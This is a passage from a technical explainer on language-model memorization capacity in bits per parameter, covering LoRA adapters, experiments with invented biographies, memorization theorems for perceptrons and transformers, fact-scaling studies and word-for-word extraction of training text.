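LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, always less than the whole model. The amount stored also depended on which layers had the adapter. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. With nearly the same number of parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, though this gap may be partly due to the learning rate, because the attention adapter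 was very sensitive to it.

A detail of the set-up can easily distort a measurement. In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a base model with random parameters, against 2.80 on the model trained on Wikipedia. The gap arose because the random model's last layer produced very small numbers, not because an adapter needs a model with useful knowledge. The small numbers kept the model from giving any token a probability above about 2 percent, and at 2 percent a token still takes more than 5 of its 11 bits to encode. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that scaled the output, capacity rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on the model trained on Wikipedia with the same change.

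Models trained on real language initially predict random text worse than a uniform guess would, because they assign higher probability to sensible word sequences. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, 364 more than a uniform guess. An adapter's measured memorization of a sequence stays at zero until it has removed this excess. Even so, the smallest adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, and these figures were still rising when training ended.

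### How much capacity fine-tuning uses

Ordinary fine-tuning may use far less than a model's full capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 2,000 three-digit additions using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the given answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it generates eight answers to each question and receives a reward for the correct ones. Both methods raised accuracy on new additions from 77 percent to about 94 percent.

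To measure the information specific to the training examples, they compared the bits saved on the 2,000 training answers with those saved on 2,000 other additions. Some of this difference could come from one set being easier, so they subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on neither set. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits and reinforcement learning about 57. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter's 2.2 million parameters could hold over 4 million bits, so either method used only a tiny part of its capacity to memorize the sums.

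They also planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user, in a different task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 percent of that in eight-digit ones. On average, the adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when the code appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets. It can only reward answers that the model generates, and the model never generated the eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning did store some information about the additions, because the model already produced the right sum in most attempts.

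### Applying the figure to much larger models

The largest models that Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity had about 20 million parameters. Llama 3 8B is 400 times larger, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 80,000 times larger.

Some evidence supports extending the straight line that far. The line holds across a 200-fold range of sizes, and three groups using different training procedures found proportional growth or a similar constant. Morris and colleagues also used the measured capacity in a formula that correctly predicted how well one can identify the training texts of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models is indirect. Li tested the factual knowledge of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about the same amount, and size explained 91 percent of the variation. Newer models did no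 better than older ones of the same size, to within the accuracy of the test. So larger models keep storing more facts, but these scores can't be converted into bits per parameter.

A direct test would take a lot of compute because random text has to be repeated many times. At 3.64 bits per parameter, it would take 41 million random sequences, or 2.6 billion tokens, to fill an 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating each sequence 500 times would require 1.3 trillion tokens of training, about a tenth of the amount used for Llama 3 8B. The same test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take around 265 trillion tokens, eight times its actual training. Five hundred exposures may also be too few. The 6.86-million-parameter model's training allowed about 57,000 exposures to each sequence in a data set just large enough to fill it.

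The measured value is a lower bound, so unlike the hard limit, it can't be used to prove that a text is too large for a model to store. It is still a useful estimate of what training achieves. Ordinary training probably stores fewer bits about particular texts than an experiment designed to fill the model, because the model sees most texts only once or a few times.

If capacity is anywhere from 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter, the compressed training text of Llama 3 8B is between 1,200 and 9,800 times larger than the model's capacity, so the uncertainty hardly matters for that model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the ratio is between 11 and 89, and it is probably not at the low end, because the finished model takes up only about 4.4 bits per parameter. Holding 3.6 bits of training text per parameter would fill over 80 percent of that storage, whereas the 16-bit models of Morris and colleagues filled 22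 percent of theirs.

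## Measuring capacity with facts

Random tokens are easy to count, but facts are closer to what a language model has to store in practice. An experimenter can also count facts in bits, as long as a program generates them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of made-up people and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, a little over half of the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found with random text. They presented the work at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

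### The invented biographies

In these experiments, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996). A program draws the values at random and writes each person's biography in six sentences, one per attribute. It picks each sentence from 50 templates and shuffles the order, so the biography comes out differently almost every time.

All values of an attribute are equally likely, so an attribute carries log₂ of the number of possible values:

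| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date (12 months, 28 days, 200 years) | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The sixth sentence gives the city where the person works. It adds no bits, because that city always follows from the employer.

The model also has to learn which people exist. There are 160 million possible names, so encoding one picked at random takes 27.3 bits. A model that has memorized which 10 million names occur still can't predict whose biography comes next, but encoding that name takes only 23.3 bits, a saving of 4 bits per person.

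That totals 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits for 10 million people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 260 million parameters to store them.

### From loss to stored bits

Most words in a biography carry no fact. One template, for instance, has the person receive "mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at some university, and once the sentence has begun, the template supplies everything except the university. An average loss over all tokens would mostly measure how well the model knows the templates. Allen-Zhu and Li instead add up the loss over only the tokens of the name and the values. With code lengths averaged over N people, the calculation is

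stored bits = N × (27.3 − code length of name) + N × (47.6 − code length of values)

Suppose a model needs 23.3 bits for the average name and 20 bits for that person's values. It has then stored 4 bits for the name and 27.6 for the values, or 31.6 bits per person, even if it gets many of the answers wrong. A model that has learned the list of 300 universities but not who attended each one gets no credit for the list, because the formula treats the possible values as known in advance.

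Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, this total is a lower bound on the memory a model needs. If models trained on random data sets of this kind reach a certain loss on average, their parameters must have at least 2^N possible states, where N is this total. The proof extends the pigeonhole argument to models that store the facts only partly and must also learn the names. The data must be random because a programmer could write any one fixed data set into the model's code, leaving the parameters nothing to store.

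### Results

The main experiments used GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and data sets about 10,000 to 10 million people. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. When every fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

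The table gives approximate capacities for the other conditions. Where Allen-Zhu and Li report a loss factor, the capacity listed is the matching baseline adjusted by that factor.

| Condition | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 16-bit | 1,000 | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 8 bits after training | 1,000 | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits after training | 1,000 | 0.7 |
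| Mixture of 32 experts | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary model, 16-bit | 100 | 1 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 100 | 0.7 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |

The value of 2 bits hardly depends on the network's design. Llama and Mistral models reached it after 1,000 exposures, and so did a GPT-2 without any MLP layers. After only 100 exposures, however, Llama and Mistral models stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and removing GPT-2's MLP layers reduced the amount it stored by a factor of more than 1.5. The design seems to affect how fast a model learns facts more than how many it can eventually hold.

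These models keep the full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when stored at 8 bits per parameter, so they use a quarter of the hard storage limit at that precision. The loss at 4 bits comes partly from rounding the parameters after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantization during training, but that doesn't always help, as the losses in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's 4-bit training runs show. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that this kind of loss can leave small, heavily quantized models still writing rare words that they can no longer define.

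The mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for any one token, yet its capacity fell by a factor of 1.3. This experimental result supports counting all of a model's parameters, as in the estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro above.

### Junk data and rare facts

For the junk experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model still had 100 exposures to each useful biography, but it stored only one-twentieth as much about them as it did without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored slightly less than it did with 100 exposures and no junk.

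When the junk data repeated the same 1,000 people, the model stored as much about the useful people as before, so dilution alone can't explain the loss. The loss comes from training on a stream of new facts that the model can't retain.

Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold, although the model was given no information about what the token meant. Developers could get a similar effect by putting the website's name at the start of each page, so that the model can learn that text after "wikipedia.org" is worth storing.

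Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with real web pages instead of artificial junk. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20 percent of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about them, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy climbed quickly once the share rose above 30 percent, and larger models began to learn the biographies at a lower share. Many exposures to a fact may therefore not be enough for a model to learn it if such facts make up too little of the training text.

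An exposure is any appearance of a fact, in any wording, so one pass over the web exposes a model to some facts far more often than others. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that a crawl of the web might state the capital of the United States a million times. The year a small museum opened may appear on three or four pages. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to frequently stated facts like the capital. For facts mentioned 100 times, the figure is at best 1 bit per parameter, and probably much less when they are mixed with ordinary web text. A small model is likely to store almost none of the facts that have only a few mentions, even if it has spare capacity. However, these experiments only tested models with up to a few billion parameters, and the largest models clearly retain some facts that are rare on the web.

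### Why the figure is lower than for random text

The two experiments give their models different tasks. A model that has memorized a random sequence predicts each token from the tokens just before it, which are always in the same order. A model trained on biographies has to connect a name with a birth date regardless of the text between them or the order of the attributes. It also uses some of its capacity to store the templates and the lists of possible values, which the formula doesn't count as knowledge.

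Training time differs too, since Morris and colleagues used many more exposures per sequence than the 1,000 per fact here. This may explain less of the difference than expected, because Basareh and colleagues also used many more exposures and still got only slightly more than 2 bits per parameter for random associations. Looking up a value from a key may take more parameters than continuing a fixed string. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

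Facts are useful only if the model can answer questions with them, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested this. They fine-tuned their models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and then asked about the other half. The models answered almost as well as they completed the original biographies. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of 1.2.

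This worked because the training data stated each fact in many wordings. When every person had one fixed biography, repeated 1,000 times, the models stored nearly as many bits but could use almost none of them to answer questions. An accurate count of stored bits can therefore be a poor measure of how much a model can use to answer questions.

Varied wording helps real models as well. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles containing the answers to a set of obscure questions. The original model answered 7 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 16 percent after training on repeated copies of the articles and 26 percent after training on paraphrases. The score rose to 66 percent when the model rewrote the articles as many kinds of study material, such as timelines, quizzes and comparisons,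 and was then trained on the results.

### An early estimate for all of Wikidata

At about the same time, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) did similar experiments with real facts in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They used a table of 10 million Chinese companies, with fields such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts for which it could reproduce at least 95 percent exactly. They tested models with up to half a billion parameters.

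Capacity again grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes over the data, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levelled off at around 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models reproduced almost no facts exactly.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the test on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They extrapolated that storing all of it would take a model with about 1 trillion parameters, not counting the embedding table, and 100 passes over the data. They concluded that a general-purpose model could hardly memorize all public facts.

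A model with enough parameters is now feasible, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. But if an average fact takes 20 tokens to state, 100 passes over 15 billion facts would take 30 trillion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for its whole training run. Storing the facts would also leave the model little capacity for anything else.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they believe exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They count 20.5 billion words in those sources, so they are assuming less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. This is a guess, and it depends on what counts as knowledge.

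The estimate for Wikidata works out to 67 parameters per fact. After 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's models would have stored 67 bits in that many parameters, enough for four birth dates. Some of the gap probably comes from the stricter counting rule, under which partial knowledge doesn't count and nearly every fact must be right. Real names and values are also longer and more varied than the invented ones.

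### Obscure facts in real models

Nobody can add up the bits of knowledge in a commercial model, because nobody has a list of the facts in its training data. Researchers can still ask the model questions and compare its score with its size. Bojie Li did this in April 2026 with the 1,400 questions mentioned earlier, and later revised the study.

Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six models of increasing size, from half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the level of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and the last level contains the questions that none of the six can answer. Some of the hardest questions are about what a computer scientist with a few dozen citations works on. Even the best models get about a quarter of the last level right.

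Across the 93 open models, the score rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.91). Five of the six models that define the levels are also among the 93, which could make the fit look better than it is, but the fit barely changes when Li predicts each model from the others alone.

The scores also show the effect of how often a fact appears in real training data. For well-known places and institutions, the models recalled the name 73 percent of the time but the founding year only 47 percent. Many pages mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. At most 15 percent of the models recalled any given researcher with fewer than 50 citations.

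Li originally aimed to use the curve to estimate the size of models from their scores when developers keep the size secret. The 90 percent prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so a score typical of a 100-billion-parameter model could come from one with 31 to 320 billion parameters. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the revised estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

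Even this range may be too narrow for closed models, because it leaves out uncertainty about the scoring method. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-ran the first version of the analysis. That version subtracted points for wrong answers but set any negative score for a level to zero, which inflated small models' scores. About 9 percent of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion.

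Li agreed that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models. He removed the penalty for wrong answers and dropped 89 flawed questions. The top of the curve still rests on little data, because very few open models have a trillion parameters or more. Some models also decline to answer when they are unsure, and the test counts each refusal as a failure to recall the fact. The method estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, far below its estimates for several earlier Opus models, and Li attributes this to more frequent refusals.

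### Can skills be compressed but not facts?

Small models have become much better at reasoning tests in recent years. According to the "densing law", a trend that other researchers proposed, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. Li uses the scores to argue that this trend holds for skills, which a model can learn to store more compactly, but not for facts. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the year takes 9 bits, and better training cannot reduce that number.

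The comparison with other tests supports a difference of this kind. The table gives the average monthly gain for models of the same size:

| Test | What it asks for | Open models | Gain per month, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science problems | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and some reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
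| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The gain on Li's questions is too small to distinguish from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this result, for example by comparing only models from the same developer, but it held in every check.

The lack of a detectable gain is still compatible with slow progress. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33 points per month, and the models span 32 months. Over that period, the central estimate of 0.13 adds up to about 4 points, as much as making a model nearly twice as large would add. The upper end corresponds to a fivefold increase in size. The densing law would predict a factor of about 600, so the data clearly rule it out for obscure facts.

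An experiment with looped models separates storing facts from reasoning more directly. A looped model runs text through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares looped and ordinary models of the same size on invented biographies and a reasoning task. Looping improved the reasoning scores, but capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter with four passes through the layers.

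However, the argument from entropy is limited because it sets only a minimum number of bits per fact, not the number of facts per parameter. A model that stores 2 bits in each 16-bit parameter is far below the hard limit, so better training could in principle fit more facts into the same model without compressing them.

Many real facts are also partly predictable. Lu and colleagues found that their models could guess the longitude of companies they had never seen when the company's name included a region. But the models didn't always use the connections between facts. They stored "this company's representative is that person" and its reverse as if they were unrelated, and did the same with two longitudes and the difference between them. A model that derived one of these facts from the rest would have room for more.

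Skills and facts also use the same parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on both the company facts and a language task, such as judging the sentiment of product reviews, it memorized fewer facts. If newer models store their skills in less space, they should have more left for facts, and their scores on Li's questions should rise. But they may fill that space with further skills, or they may miss obscure facts because they have seen them too few times, not because they lack space.

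Lin and colleagues' largest experiment supports the second explanation. They had a model rewrite all of Wikipedia into a trillion tokens of study material, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8 trillion tokens, half from this material and half from ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, close to the 24.9 percent of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters. On TriviaQA, a broader quiz, its score rose only from 64.3 to 68.5 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The small model clearly had room for more facts, at least of the kind SimpleQA tests, but the larger model still held many more overall.

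## Whether storage must grow in proportion to parameters

In most of the experiments so far, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Several theorems prove that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N labelled examples, which is about a thousand parameters for a million examples. These results are compatible because the theorems let each parameter have as many digits as necessary, whereas the experiments used ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

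### Two random patterns per weight

The oldest result of this kind concerns the perceptron, a network with a single layer and one output. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964; journal version 1965), Cover calculated how many random patterns with random yes-or-no labels a perceptron can learn, and found a capacity of "two random patterns per adaptive weight".

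The proof counts the labellings that a perceptron can produce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version. A perceptron with d weights divides the space of patterns with a flat surface. Suppose it can produce C(p, d) labellings of p patterns, and we add one more pattern. Every old labelling still works with at least one label for the new pattern. Both labels work if the surface can pass exactly through the new pattern, since a tiny shift then puts the pattern on either side. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one weight, so this happens for C(p, d − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

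C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1)

With two weights, a perceptron can produce all 4 labellings of two patterns, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, 8 of the 16 labellings of four, and 10 of the 32 labellings of five. With any number of weights, it can produce exactly half of the labellings when there are two patterns per weight. The share falls more sharply around that point as the number of weights grows. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can learn nearly every labelling of 1,800 random patterns, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200.

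Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 by a different method. She calculated the fraction of weight settings that label every pattern correctly, which *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) calls the Gardner volume. In a large perceptron, this fraction shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight. Her method also works for patterns that are similar to one another. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives a higher capacity for such patterns, still proportional to the number of inputs. But according to *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, the capacity can fall below two patterns per weight if similar patterns have different labels.

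These results allow weights with unlimited digits, but a perceptron can't use the extra digits to learn more random labels. Adding a second layer makes little difference. *Capacity of Two-Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Binary Weights* cites proofs that a two-layer network's capacity is at least roughly proportional to its number of weights, and at most a logarithmic factor higher. Extra digits are much more useful in deep networks.

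### Packing many labels into one weight

A single number with enough digits can encode a whole library. The number of parameters therefore doesn't limit the amount of information by itself, but a network also has to be able to read the digits. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a network that does this with about √N parameters for N labelled points. It works in three stages:

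1. The first layers map each point to a position on a line, with all positions at least 2 apart.
2. The positions form about √N groups of about √N neighbours. Two long whole numbers, both stored as weights, describe each group. One contains the positions in binary, written one after another, and the other contains the labels. Labels of 1, 0, 1 and 1, for example, become the binary number 1011, which is 11.
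3. For a given input, the network selects the two numbers that belong to its group. It reads out the positions one at a time, compares each with the input, and outputs the label stored at the matching place.

Each unit in this network outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A few units together can compute a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1 exposes its binary digits one by one. The network is only 12 units wide but about √N layers deep, because reading a long weight takes many layers.

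Networks of this type can't do much better, however many digits their weights have. Vardi and colleagues cite an older theorem showing that W parameters can produce every labelling of at most about W² points. The points must also be a minimum distance apart, because otherwise some sets of N points need at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

Each long weight takes about √N bits. Vardi and colleagues prove by the pigeonhole argument that this is unavoidable, because W parameters of B bits each can store N yes-or-no labels only if W × B is at least N. They also show that networks close to this limit exist for any precision up to about √N bits. For a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the possibilities include:

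| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million |
| 62,500 | 16 | 1 million |

If the precision stays at 16 bits, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of labels. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses the same construction for networks whose answers must stay the same when the input changes slightly, and the weights again need up to about √N bits.

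Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find solutions with far fewer parameters than labels. Training seems unlikely to find the solution they construct, because its weights have many digits and the last digits matter as much as the first, so rounding a weight loses some of the labels.

### The same result for transformers

Kajitsuka and Sato extended the theorem to transformers in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024; presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations). They consider N token sequences, each with a label for its last position, which plays the role of the next token. A transformer can memorize these labels with about √N parameters. The length of the sequences hardly affects this number, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position.

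In their construction, a first network turns every token into a number. A single attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence, which gives each sequence its own identifying value. A second network, of the kind Vardi and colleagues designed, then maps that value to the sequence's label. The average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today" must have the same label unless the input encodes the position of each token.

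This transformer has about √N parameters, and each needs about √N bits, so together they take about N bits. N yes-or-no labels also contain N bits, so the construction doesn't beat the information limit. Kajitsuka and Sato point out that it matches the limit up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that a transformer can memorize the labels using more parameters with fewer bits each, in the same proportions as in the table.

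The extreme case is unrealistic for a model like Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If we treat each token as the label of the text before it, about 4 million parameters would be enough to memorize them all, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 2,000 times as many. But each of the 4 million parameters would need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

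### A width that grows with the logarithm of the number of facts

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported that trained transformers can also do much better than proportional growth. Their facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each data set has 3 relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities, each of which is a single token. For every combination of an entity and a relation, a program picks a random entity as the answer, which makes 45 to 49,920 facts. The model, a one-layer version of GPT-2, has to give the right answer the highest probability for every fact.

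For each data set, they looked for the smallest width at which training succeeded. They ran 60 tuning trials for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random seeds per trial. Training lasted up to 40,000 steps, and every step included all the facts. When they used random batches instead, an unlucky batch could set training back so far that the model seemed to need a greater width.

The smallest width rose only from 3.3 to 19, averaged over the seeds, while the number of facts rose 1,100-fold. The best fit was

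width = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A statistical test rejected a power law only when the largest data sets were included. For data sets of at most 6,240 facts, a power law also fitted acceptably.

The parameters outside the embedding table grow roughly with the square of the width, so their number rises very slowly. The embedding table has a row for every entity and relation, so it grows with the data:

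| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter, without the table | Bits per parameter, with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 360 | 6.7 | 56% | 3.9 | 1.71 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

In the largest data set, each answer is one of 16,640 entities and takes 14 bits, so the facts contain 700,000 bits. The model has only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. These are 32-bit numbers and can hold at most 148,000 bits, so at least 79 percent of the information must be in the embedding table. Across all 321,000 parameters, the model stores an average of 2.18 bits per parameter, close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found. This average hardly changes across the six largest data sets.

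The width grows logarithmically with the number of entities because total storage grows nearly in proportion to the total number of parameters. Every three facts add one entity, and each entity adds a row to the embedding table. If the table stores nearly everything, each row must hold three answers of log₂ n bits each, where n is the number of entities. At b bits per parameter, this takes a width of about 3 log₂ n ÷ b. For 16,640 entities and 2.18 bits per parameter, the formula gives 19.3, and the experiment found 19.

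Basareh and colleagues also varied the vocabulary size while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 entities and one relation, but 96 entities and 96 relations required a width of 45. Their figures imply storage of 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case, where the embedding table holds 99 percent of the parameters, and 1.8 in the second, where it holds about a quarter. Storage near 2 bits per parameter is therefore not specific to embedding tables.

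Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary, so their embedding tables don't gain a row for each new person or place. Additional facts eventually have to go into the other layers. If the number of layers is also fixed, their width must grow at least about as fast as the square root of the number of facts. The experiments didn't test this case.

Adding layers had a similar effect. At a width of 8, one layer could memorize 730 facts and 16 layers could memorize 4,850, only about 6.6 times as many. But each answer takes more bits when there are more entities, and the embedding table also grows. The two models stored about 2.0 and 1.9 bits per parameter, respectively. The deeper models may also have needed more training, since they typically used 77 to 91 percent of the allowed steps, compared with 51 percent for one layer.

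The constant seems to depend on the design. Basareh and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3, a newer open design from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that storing 6,240 facts required a width of only 6 instead of 14. This would be about 2.7 bits per parameter even if the model used separate embedding tables for input and output.

Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate. Their total for GPT-2 gives little support for this, because it is about the same as the earlier estimate for facts and lower than the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured with random text.

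### Symmetric and two-step relations

When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the smallest width grew much faster, as N to the power of 0.73 to 0.77. Tuning also determined whether the models could use rules in the data. In one kind of data set, every relation was symmetric (if A is a sibling of B, B is a sibling of A). In another, one relation followed from two others (if A is the mother of B and B is a parent of C, A is the grandmother of C). A model that uses the rule has to store only about half of the facts in the first kind of data set, or two-thirds in the second.

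With full tuning, both kinds of data needed a smaller width than random facts at every size from 360 facts up, but with limited tuning they needed the same width. Limited tuning may partly explain why the models of Lu and colleagues stored a fact and its reverse as if they were unrelated. Basareh and colleagues describe the tuning in that study as similarly limited.

Using a rule reduces the number of bits a model has to store, so the same parameters can cover more facts. The number of facts a model can store can therefore rise with the amount of structure in the data, even though the number of bits each parameter can hold doesn't change.

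### Counting bits instead of parameters

The counting argument has to compare the number of bits in the training text with the number of bits in the parameters, which depends on the parameters' precision as well as how many there are. A large number of training tokens per parameter doesn't by itself prove that the text doesn't fit, because a few million parameters with enough digits could memorize all of Llama 3's training tokens.

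At fixed precision, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the information stored, but the precision doesn't determine how many bits each parameter will hold in practice. The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter apply to particular designs and training methods. The theorems allow much better ones, since the networks of Vardi and colleagues come within logarithmic factors of the hard limit at any fixed precision. Even if training filled all 16 bits of every parameter, Llama 3 8B would still be about 300 times too small to store its training text.

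## How much training text can be recovered word for word

Llama 3 8B can't store its whole training text, but it has room for millions of articles. Researchers test whether a model has stored a given text by trying to extract it, which means getting the model to output a passage of the text exactly or nearly exactly. If the passage is long and unusual and isn't in the prompt, it must come from the model's parameters.

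The amount of training text researchers recover depends heavily on the test. Early tests missed much of what models had stored, and tests that used very short passages counted text a model could have produced without storing it.

### Continuing a passage from the training data

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 can reproduce some of its training text word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples to which it gave an unusually high probability, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 appeared word for word in the training data, some of them in only a single document. Before 2020, many people assumed that large language models copied almost nothing, since GPT-2's loss was only about 10 percent lower on its training text than on new text. But that difference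 is an average, and it can be small even when the model has memorized some passages.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) estimated what share of its training text a model can reproduce, which samples like these can't show. They gave a model the beginning (the prefix) of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each prefix had only one possible continuation.

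"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. In a sample that overrepresented repeated passages, a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages word for word. The largest model completed 33 percent when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65 percent when given the preceding 450. The rate also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, and removing duplicates before training lowers the rate further.

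Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so they might complete more passages without having stored them. Carlini and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

Some model families memorize less than others. Even a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile but wasn't identical to it, and Meta had removed duplicates, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether the different data or the deduplication explained the gap.

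The rates are much lower for passages drawn at random. The largest GPT-Neo model correctly completed the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token passage 7 percent of the time, and GPT-2 did so 2 percent of the time. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1 percent of the Pile could be extracted from the GPT-Neo model because of memorization. Other models given shorter prefixes often reproduce around 1 percent of random passages, or a little less.

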